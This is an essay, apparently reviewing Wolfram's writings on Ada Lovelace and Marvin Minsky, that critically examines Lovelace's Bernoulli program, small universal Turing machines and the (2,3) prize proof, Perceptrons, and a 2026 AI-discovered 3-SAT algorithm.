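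A reader pointed this out in a comment under Wolfram's essay, along with a deeper problem. On each repetition, operation 21 needs a Bernoulli number from a new column, but a variable card specifies one fixed column. Lovelace wrote that such changes follow a regular law and "are easily provided for", without explaining how. In a letter to Babbage, she said she had avoided committing herself on whether the engine would need extra cards, and added, "Here comes in the intrigante and politician!" Her 25 operation cards would work for any n, but her claim that the same 75 variable cards could serve for every later number does not fit the engine as Rojas describes it.

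### Who did the work?

Several historians have doubted that Lovelace contributed much. Bruce Collier, who wrote a Harvard thesis on Babbage's engines in 1970, thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that Babbage wrote the Notes. Allan Bromley, who spent years studying the engine's drawings, argued in 1990 that Babbage had prepared all the programs in the Notes, most of them years earlier, and that Lovelace did not know enough to write one. Dorothy Stein, in her 1985 biography, presented Lovelace as a weak mathematician, partly because she had translated a misprint in Menabrea's article, *cos* for the French *cas* ("case"), as if it meant a cosine.

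The case against her mathematics has since weakened. Fuegi and Francis reply that Menabrea had missed the same misprint, and that Babbage also checked the translation. In 2017, the historians of mathematics Christopher Hollings, Ursula Martin and Adrian Rice re-examined her correspondence with De Morgan and found that earlier scholars had put the letters in the wrong order. With the order corrected, she looks like a capable student who asked searching questions but was still learning the calculus of her day.

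Bromley's point about earlier programs is stronger. Rojas (2023), in *The first computer program*, counts 26 programming examples that Babbage wrote between 1836 and 1841. The first numbered one, dated August 4, 1837, solves a pair of equations, ax + by + c = 0 and a′x + b′y + c′ = 0. It finds x with four multiplications, two subtractions and a division, then finds y. So Lovelace was not the first programmer. Her table six years later also used much the same format as Babbage's, which listed operations and columns and marked each time a column received a new number.

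Wolfram's case for Lovelace doesn't depend on her being first. He looked through Babbage's surviving sketches and found some simple recurrence relations and a multiplication of polynomials, but "nothing as sophisticated—or as clean" as the Bernoulli computation. He concludes that Babbage helped but she was "definitely the driver". Mann found this convincing.

Wolfram dismisses Babbage's own recollection too quickly. In his 1864 autobiography, Babbage wrote that Lovelace had done the algebra for all the examples except the Bernoulli numbers, which he had offered to do to save her the trouble. He added that she sent his work back after finding "a grave mistake". Wolfram concludes that the passage "says almost nothing" beyond Babbage having made suggestions. But Babbage specifically claims the algebra behind the most advanced example, and his claim agrees with a letter in which Lovelace asks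 him for "the necessary data and formulae". The choice of problem was not entirely hers either, since Babbage had already discussed computing Bernoulli numbers on the engine in a letter from about 1841.

Turning a formula into a table of operations is a separate job, and the letters suggest that Lovelace did it. She reports making the table and diagram "with extreme care" and describes her husband inking over her pencil. When the count of variable cards went wrong, she told Babbage that "you and I between us have made a mess of it" and sent a correction. She also scolded him for altering her manuscript and muddling its meaning. Babbage wrote that the more he read her Notes, the more they surprised him, which suggests that they were not his own work.

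The letters leave some details unclear. Fuegi and Francis date Lovelace's request for the Bernoulli formulas to July 10, but they date a letter discussing operations 13 to 23 of the finished table to July 4, so at least one of those dates must be wrong. Most likely, Babbage supplied the machine, the style of table and probably the formula, and Lovelace worked out most of the program and wrote the text.

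### Did she see universal computation?

Wolfram's largest claim is that Lovelace was the first person to glimpse universal computation "with any clarity". The passage people usually quote in her favor comes from Note A, where she defines an operation as any process that changes the relation between two or more things, and says the engine might act on things other than numbers. If composers could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form, the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". She adds that she does not know whether Babbage saw his invention this way. Doron Swade, a historian of Babbage's engines whom Fuegi and Francis interviewed, thinks he did not. In Swade's view, Babbage saw machines for handling quantities, while Lovelace saw that numbers could stand for other things.

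This was a remarkable idea for 1843, but it is different from universal computation. In his 1950 paper, Turing calls a machine universal if, with the right program and enough storage, it can mimic any machine that moves in jumps between definite states. A machine could arrange musical notes without being universal. A machine that handles only numbers can be universal, because numbers can encode everything else.

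A less famous passage in the same Note gives Wolfram better support. Lovelace describes the engine without its cards as being in a "neutral or zero state", ready to receive any function. As one example, she says that with the right cards the Analytical Engine could do the Difference Engine's job without the limit of seven columns, which is a clear case of a general machine taking over the work of a special-purpose one.

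But Lovelace was thinking of mathematical formulas. She says the engine's powers extend as far as our knowledge of the laws of analysis, and she never suggests that it could follow a description of any other machine whatever. Turing regarded the Analytical Engine as universal, but he did not think she had the idea. He wrote of the argument that the engine could therefore mimic a learning machine: "Probably this argument did not occur to the Countess or to Babbage." Wolfram mentions that Turing read her Notes, but not this remark. Her insight about symbols is easier to defend than the claim Wolfram makes for her.

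Even the engine's universality took some work to establish, because its cards could not encode the instruction "use the column whose number is stored in column C", which modern programs do constantly. Rojas shows a way around this in which the program subtracts 1 from C and uses column 1 if the result is zero. Otherwise it subtracts 1 again and uses column 2 if the result is now zero, and so on, with a separate block of cards for each column. This method is extremely slow, but it lets the engine simulate a Turing machine whose tape fits in the store. The same method could also have found the right column for each repetition in the Bernoulli program.

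### "No pretensions whatever to originate anything"

Lovelace opens Note G by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She writes that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She explains that the engine works through mathematics that people have already set out and cannot anticipate "any analytical relations or truths".

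Wolfram takes this as the traditional view of programming, in which people write programs to do things they already know how to do. He also notes that Lovelace expected some discoveries to come indirectly, because people would see mathematics in a new way when they put it into a form the engine could use.

In reply, Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could learn, but this did not show that such machines were impossible. He also said that machines often took him by surprise. People think this cannot happen, he argued, because they assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He added that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, so it is strange to say that the machine does only what the teacher knows how to order.

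The reply about surprise does not really answer Lovelace, because she never said people would know the results in advance. She chose the Bernoulli numbers to show that the engine could work something out "without having been worked out by human head or hands first".

Wolfram's experiments with simple programs strengthen Turing's point about consequences. Rule 30 shows that a person can know how to give an order without knowing what will come of it.

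Lovelace even considered this kind of experiment in Note F, where she says that people might invent laws for series "in an arbitrary manner", set the engine to work on them and get results they would not otherwise have thought of. She doubted that this would be of much practical use and regarded it as "a kind of philosophical amusement". Wolfram does not quote the passage, although it is the closest thing in the Notes to his own method.

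Rule 30 does not refute her, though, since a person still has to notice that the pattern is interesting. A harder test came in October 2026, with a problem in logic called 3-SAT. Given n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions with up to three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", the task is to find out whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice can take 2ⁿ attempts, or about a billion for 30 variables. The hypothesis, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that the time needed in the worst case is exponential, with an exponent that grows in proportion to n.

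Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. It also counts the choices of values that work. According to the paper's provenance statement, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model on the presentation. The result is also written in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

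Taken literally, Lovelace's description does not fit this machine. Nobody knew how to order a computer to solve 3-SAT this fast, and the model found the kind of "analytical truth" that she said the engine could not anticipate. She also wrote that the engine's job was to help make available "what we are already acquainted with", but the website hosting the paper labels it as primarily AI-generated text, with human understanding of only "some parts".

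A defender of Lovelace could answer that she was describing one machine, with cards that people had to prepare by hand, and that she was right about it. This is fair, but it does not defend the general objection that Turing named after her. If the Analytical Engine was universal, it could have run the same model with enough storage and time. The difference is that the model's program came from training rather than from someone writing out each step.

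The defender could also say that the originality belongs to people, because people built the model and trained it on human writing, and the paper cites 92 earlier works. Turing answered this too, by asking who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed "planted in him by teaching", or the effect of following well-known principles. If learning from others rules out originality, it rules it out for mathematicians too. The defender could still insist that originating something requires caring about the question, or understanding why the answer matters. We can't tell from the algorithm alone whether the model did either, but Lovelace's sentence was about what a machine can produce, and on that point her objection no longer holds.

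## Marvin Minsky: small machines, neural networks and a long friendship

Wolfram knew Turing, Leibniz and Lovelace only through the papers they left, but Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was his friend. Minsky trained as a mathematician and started MIT's AI laboratory with John McCarthy, who invented the programming language LISP. *Farewell, Marvin Minsky (1927–2016)* (Wolfram, 2016) combines a portrait of Minsky with a memoir.

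Wolfram met Minsky around 1979, when Wolfram was a teenager working on physics at Caltech and went to see Richard Feynman one weekend. Minsky was also visiting Feynman, and he kept raising unexpected topics. On a drive through Pasadena, he pointed out everything an AI would have to work out to drive, with "no apparent concern" for the actual driving. From 1981, Wolfram discussed all his major projects with Minsky, beginning with SMP, Wolfram's first large software system. Minsky gave him drafts of *The Society of Mind*, his book on how thinking works. Minsky told him "You really did it, Steve" at one of their last meetings, when Minsky's health was failing.

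Wolfram is our only source for that verdict, which praises him. But he is frank about how much he and Minsky often differed. He suspects that his interest in natural science seemed "a bit alien" to Minsky, and he admits he often did not understand the software and hardware that supposedly put Minsky's theories into practice. Their work overlapped most in the study of very small Turing machines.

### Four thousand machines, then three million

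Around 1960 Minsky wanted to know how little it takes to make a computer, or perhaps a brain. He and Daniel Bobrow, a student at MIT, went through all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two colors. Most of them repeat themselves. A few produce nested patterns, which contain smaller copies of themselves, and none does anything more complicated. Minsky set the task as the final exercise in his 1967 textbook, noting that he and Bobrow had done it "by a tedious reduction to thirty-odd cases (unpublishable)".

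Years later Minsky told Wolfram that after so much effort he had not felt like going further. The next machines to try would have been those with two states and three colors. Each has six rules, and each rule has 12 options (3 colors × 2 directions × 2 next states), so there are 12⁶ = 2,985,984 machines. Wolfram looked at these in 1991 and found a few that generate immense complexity. He concludes that Minsky had come "extremely close" to his own central discovery.

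Minsky needed only one more color to find complex machines, but that color multiplies the number of machines by 729, and very few of them are complex. Sorting cases by hand would probably not have found them. He also already knew from tag systems, which the logician Emil Post studied in 1921, that simple rules can have complicated results. Post's best-known example works on a string of 0s and 1s. Each step adds 00 to the end if the first symbol is 0, or 1101 if it is 1, then deletes the first three symbols. For example, 10010 becomes 101101.

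Post had hoped to prove general facts about tag systems, but he found that even very simple ones behaved in extremely complicated ways (Neary and Woods, 2011, *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*). Forty years later Minsky proved that tag systems can perform universal computation. Minsky had therefore met the phenomenon that Wolfram says he just missed. Wolfram went further by looking for it everywhere and treating it as a general fact about nature.

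### Whose record was it?

In 1956 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked how small a universal Turing machine could be, and in the early 1960s Minsky and Shigeru Watanabe competed to find the smallest. Minsky's best machine, from 1962, had seven states and four symbols. It simulates tag systems that delete two symbols at a time. Those systems can simulate any Turing machine, so Minsky's machine can too.

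Wolfram writes that this machine kept its record "essentially unbroken for 40 years", until he published a universal (2,5) machine in *A New Kind of Science*, and that he felt a little guilty about taking the record away. But Yurii Rogozhin, a Moldovan computer scientist, had by then found a universal machine with four states and six symbols, which he included in *Small universal Turing machines* (1996). Size is usually measured as states times symbols, which gives 24 for Rogozhin's machine and 28 for Minsky's. *Yurii Rogozhin's Contributions to the Field of Small Universal Turing Machines* (Woods and Neary, 2015) reports that Rogozhin's also needs fewer instructions, 22 against 27. Wolfram knew about this work, as a note to his 2002 book, *History [of universal Turing machines]*, lists seven of Rogozhin's machines and gives 24 as the smallest product.

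A second difficulty, also raised in the note, is that Rogozhin's machines can halt and Wolfram's typically do not. An ordinary universal machine starts with a finite input on an otherwise blank tape and stops when the computation it simulates stops. A weakly universal machine starts with a fixed pattern that repeats forever on each side of the input. If only one side has such a pattern, the machine is semi-weakly universal.

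Neary and Woods explain why this makes smaller machines possible. A universal machine often marks symbols in its stored program as it reads them and must later restore them. If the tape holds endless copies of the program, the machine can leave the marked copy behind and move on to a fresh one.

Wolfram's (2,5) machine is universal only in the weak sense. It imitates rule 110, a cellular automaton in which a cell turns black if it or its right neighbor is black, unless the cell and both its neighbors are all black. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved rule 110 universal using repeating patterns on both sides. The step from rule 110 to the (2,5) machine had a gap, which *Is Wolfram and Cook's (2,5) Turing machine really universal?* (2012) filled ten years after the book came out.

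| Machine | Year | States × symbols | Tape outside the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky's (7,4) | 1962 | 28 | blank |
| Watanabe's (5,4) | 1972 | 20 | repeating pattern on one side |
| Rogozhin's (4,6) | by 1996 | 24 | blank |
| Wolfram's (2,5) | 2002 | 10 | repeating patterns on both sides |
| Wolfram's (2,3) | 2007 (proof) | 6 | infinite pattern that does not repeat |

None of the obvious ways to compare the machines supports Wolfram's story. If only ordinary machines count, his (2,5) machine is ineligible, and Rogozhin's has a smaller product of states and symbols than Minsky's. If repeating patterns are allowed, Watanabe had beaten Minsky by 1972, with fewer states and the same number of symbols. Requiring a record-breaker to have no more states and no more symbols than Minsky's machine would exclude Rogozhin's, which has six symbols, but also Wolfram's, which has five.

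### The prize for the (2,3) machine

Wolfram had picked out one of the three million (2,3) machines that he thought was probably universal. In May 2007 he offered $25,000 to anyone who could settle the question. Wolfram Science lists Minsky on the *Prize Committee*, along with the logician Martin Davis and others. Alex Smith, a 20-year-old engineering student in Birmingham, England, sent in a proof 47 days later. Wolfram (2007), in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved*, says the first version fell short because it in effect needed a separate universal computer to set up each program. Smith revised it, and in October Wolfram announced that Smith had won with a 40-page proof.

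Smith first showed that the machine can carry out any finite number of steps of a cyclic tag system, a relative of Post's systems. A universal machine must also handle computations of unknown length, so Smith filled the tape with an infinite series of starting conditions, each supporting a longer run than the one before. Smith told Scientific American, for *A New Kind of Science Author Pays Brainy Undergrad $25,000*, that the method is so inefficient that working out 2 + 2 would take more memory than any known computer has.

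Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected within days on a mailing list for logicians. In *Smallest universal machine*, Pratt (2007) took Smith to have shown that an encoder and the (2,3) machine are universal together and that the encoder alone is not, and to have inferred that the (2,3) machine must be universal. He later called this inference an "elementary fallacy". His counterexample used two pushdown automata, simple machines whose only memory is a stack and which can reach only its top item. Neither is universal by itself, but the pair is, because their stacks can serve as the two halves of a Turing machine's tape.

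In *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (2007), Smith answered that his encoder passes information in only one direction. Hector Zenil, one of the prize's organizers, made a similar point in *Smallest universal machine* (2007). Two weak machines can make a universal one if they interact at every step, but Smith's encoder acts only once, before the computation begins.

This is a good answer to the example of the two stacks, but it leaves open how much help the starting tape may give. An arbitrary infinite tape could hold the answers to problems that no computer can solve, and a trivial machine could then read them off. Todd Rowland of Wolfram Research accepted this in *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (2007). He called Smith's non-repeating tape "controversial" but defended it as a natural extension of the repeating tapes that other researchers already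 allowed, since a very weak process can generate it. He also mentioned that Minsky had allowed only finite inputs when he posed the problem of the smallest universal machine in 1967. Smith's machine therefore did not qualify under the definition in Minsky's own textbook, although Minsky was helping to award the prize for it.

How much he helped is uncertain. In the obituary, Wolfram says Minsky "got quite involved in some of the technical details" of validating the proof. In a message that Pratt quotes, Davis wrote that, as far as he knew, no committee member had judged whether the proof was valid, and that the Wolfram organization seemed to have decided this alone. Zenil replied that the committee had held the proof for a couple of months and some members had asked for clarifications, but nobody had expected them to go through the details, which Wolfram's staff did. The accounts are compatible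 if Minsky discussed particular points without vouching for the whole proof, and Davis may not have known about those discussions. Still, the obituary makes Minsky's part sound larger than anything the organizers described in 2007.

The proof finally came out in 2020 as Smith's *Universality of Wolfram's 2, 3 Turing Machine*, in *Complex Systems*, a journal Wolfram founded. Specialists treat it as a result about a weaker kind of universality. Calude (2011), in *Simplicity via provability for universal prefix-free Turing machines*, lists it among proofs of "weak forms" of universality. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) describes the machine as universal "in a certain sense", and notes that Smith never says what happens when the simulated tag system halts. It also warns that bad typesetting made parts of the journal version incomprehensible.

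No standard (2,3) machine appears to be universal in the ordinary sense. Woods and Neary report that a general procedure can determine whether any such machine will halt, which would be impossible if one of them were universal. The proof that this procedure exists was unpublished when they wrote.

Wolfram counted the result as evidence for his Principle of Computational Equivalence, since he had predicted universality from the machine's complicated behavior. McCarthy was less impressed by this line of research. In a comment that Aaronson reproduces in *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*, he recalled thinking in the 1950s that the smallest universal machine would reveal something about the nature of computation. "Unfortunately, it didn't," he wrote, adding that the encodings became more elaborate as the machines became simpler. This fairly describes Smith's tape, and it weakens the (2,3) machine as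 evidence for Wolfram's principle, because much of the complexity has moved from the rules to the input.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky began with neural networks. He built one of the first neural network machines in 1951 and wrote his 1954 doctoral thesis on the mathematics of such networks. In 1969, he and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a study of what a simple class of networks cannot do.

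A perceptron makes decisions by weighing evidence. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Exclusive-or is a standard example of something a single unit of this kind cannot compute. The output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

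- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ. This means w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights works.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third outputs 1 when the first is on and the second is off.

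The perceptrons that Minsky and Papert (1969) studied in *Perceptrons* have a first stage of small detectors, so exclusive-or is easy for them if one detector can see both inputs. One of the book's theorems is that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each detector sees only a small part of the picture. The proof uses four long figures that differ only at the two ends. The first is disconnected. Changing either end alone makes it connected, but changing both leaves it disconnected, so the ends act as the two inputs in the exclusive-or argument. No detector can see both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the total whether or not the other end has changed. Either change alone pushes the total over the threshold, and both together push it higher still, so the perceptron wrongly accepts the last figure as connected.

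Wolfram says the book proved that perceptrons could not, in Minsky's words, "do anything interesting". Minsky may have put it this way in conversation, but the theorems are about particular tasks and restrictions. Minsky and Papert chose to study perceptrons because these machines can perform computations that are "nontrivial, both in practical and in mathematical respects".

Wolfram also says that people took the book to cover every kind of neural network, "to Marvin's later chagrin", and that research all but stopped. The theorems do not cover every kind, but Minsky and Papert gave that reading some encouragement. Near the end of the book, they discussed networks with many layers and wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is harsh, because in the same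 sentence Minsky and Papert called it an important research problem to explain or reject the judgment. But they had also dismissed most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". A reader in 1969 could reasonably conclude that two leading experts expected little from neural networks of any depth.

The book did not stop the research by itself, either. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) examines what he calls the official interpretation, that neural networks had failed and researchers had to abandon them. He argues that this view took hold because symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules written by people, was establishing itself as the legitimate approach, with its own system for allocating resources. Minsky and Papert led one of the main centers of symbolic AI. Minsky may well have regretted how people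 read the book, but he was more involved in the turn away from neural networks than Wolfram's account suggests.

### Symbolic AI and *The Society of Mind*

Wolfram's own career owes more to the symbolic side. In 1961 Minsky's student James Slagle wrote a LISP program that solved calculus problems by manipulating formulas. To integrate x·cos(x²), for example, a program of this kind can replace x² with a new variable u, which leaves ½·cos(u), a form it has a rule for. The answer is ½·sin(x²). Minsky told Wolfram that he wanted the program to be as human as possible, so it occasionally stopped and printed "Give me a cookie", and the user had to type "A cookie" before it would go on.

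The program was primitive by later standards, but it began a series of projects at MIT that led to MACSYMA, an algebra system Wolfram used in the 1970s. He says MACSYMA "in many ways launched" his work on SMP and eventually Mathematica. Wolfram looks for connections like this in all four portraits, and here he can draw on his own experience.

Minsky moved on from mathematics to studying things any child can do. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he argued that a mind consists of many small agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent finds a block, another picks it up and another puts it in place. Minsky's student Danny Hillis was meanwhile building the Connection Machine, a computer with a huge number of simple processors. People around the project believed it would put one of Minsky's theories of the brain into practice. Wolfram, a consultant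 to Hillis's company, used it to simulate fluids.

Wolfram thinks the book's ideas, one to a page, are "often good, but sometimes not", and that a reader really needed Minsky there to argue for them. He believes Minsky saw the book as his greatest work and was disappointed by its reception. He partly blames the timing, because AI was "at its lowest ebb" in the 1980s. That is doubtful for 1986, when companies were still spending heavily on expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists. The slump came soon afterwards. A more likely problem is that Minsky described hundreds of agents without providing a program to test.

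### Neural networks after all

For most of his career, Wolfram did not expect neural networks to succeed. In 2015 his company released an image identifier based on one, and he sent Minsky a link with the message "I never thought neural networks would actually work… but…". They never got to talk about it. In the obituary, Wolfram compares the history of neural networks to that of the (2,2) machines, saying that in both cases there was much richer behavior just beyond what Minsky had studied.

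The comparison is only partly right. The complex (2,3) machines show their complexity as soon as anyone runs them. A network with more layers does nothing useful until it is trained, which took better methods, far more data and computers that did not exist in 1969. Minsky could have found the complex Turing machines by searching longer, but he could not have found a working image identifier that way.

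In 2023, Wolfram wrote a long explanation of ChatGPT for general readers. He took its success as a scientific discovery that language is simpler and more law-like than people had assumed. He also suggested that writing an essay is a computationally shallower task than it had seemed. This explanation does not extend easily to the model that found a new algorithm for 3-SAT in October 2026. His more recent plan to have language models call on the Wolfram Language gives neural networks a much larger role than he expected in 2015.

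Minsky did not live to see any of this, and his concerns about AI were different. In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, he warned that it is dangerous to hand our wishes to machines without understanding how they will carry them out, especially machines that can make themselves more powerful. A standard AI textbook also credits him with the example of a program that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Wolfram's obituary of Minsky does not mention these warnings.

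Minsky would probably have enjoyed talking to language models but been dissatisfied with them as a theory of the mind. He complained for years that AI programs lacked common sense about everyday life, and the models now have a great deal of it. But in a 2007 interview with the magazine *Discover* he told researchers not to look for one method that solves everything. He wanted twenty or thirty methods, with something above them to choose the right one for each problem. A language model that chooses when to use a calculator or a search engine looks a little like this, though a single method of training produced most of its abilities. Minsky also wanted to know how thinking works, and people can train a network without learning how it works.
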